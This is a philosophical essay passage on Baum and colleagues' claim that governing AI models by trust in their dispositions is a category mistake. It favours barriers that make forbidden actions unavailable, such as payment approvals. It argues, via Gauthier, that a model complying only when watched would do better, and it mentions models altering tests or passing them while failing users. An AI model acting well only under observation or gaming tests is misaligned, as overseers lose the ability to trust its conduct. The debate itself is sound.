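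They call the other problem a category mistake. Even if developers could verify that a model had good dispositions, they would be asking the wrong thing of the wrong kind of agent. Baum and colleagues test this against the philosopher David Gauthier's defence of keeping agreements when cheating would go unnoticed. Gauthier argued that people disposed to keep their agreements do better than opportunists, provided others can judge their dispositions better than chance and can exclude cheats from future cooperation. Baum and colleagues think a trained model meets neither condition. Training can't detect its dispositions, and it has no lasting interests that exclusion would damage, since retraining or replacement doesn't harm the model itself. So a model that complies only when someone is watching does better by Gauthier's own test.

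Baum and colleagues add that people who trust someone's moral judgement usually give that person a standing to act on it. A trusted doctor may weigh the reasons, make exceptions and explain herself afterwards. We accept this partly because we have nothing better and partly because people have a claim to it. Baum and colleagues hold that deployed systems have no such claim by default, so governing them by trust would give them the final say wherever nobody is watching. For firm prohibitions, they want the forbidden action to be unavailable. They compare this to the law on trustees and others who manage someone else's affairs, which removes the option that creates a conflict of interest when nobody can verify people's motives. Similarly, a system that handles a company's payments might be unable to pay a new account until a person has approved it.

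In some old versions of computer solitaire, when the player puts a card in the wrong place, it jumps back to where it was. It would be odd to say that the player obeys the rule, because she can't break it. It would be odd to say that the payment system obeys its prohibition for the same reason. Baum and colleagues accept this, and say that refraining shouldn't be an achievement. Their proposal gives the system no reason to respect the prohibition, but the system doesn't need one for that part of its conduct.

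"Category mistake" seems too strong, though. One can want good dispositions in an agent without giving it the final say, just as a shop can hire honest cashiers and still count the money at the end of the day. The argument is more convincing as a warning against relying on good dispositions where a barrier would be enough. It also assumes that these systems have no claim to the standing we give people, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think this could turn out to be false of some future systems.

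Baum and colleagues also allow that some norms, such as those against manipulation and misleading framing, are too open-ended to enforce with barriers and may require something like a disposition. Writing good software is probably similar. A developer can lock the test files so that a model can't alter them, but nobody can list in advance every way a program could pass its tests and still fail the people who use it. Preventing those failures depends largely on whether the model cares if the program works.
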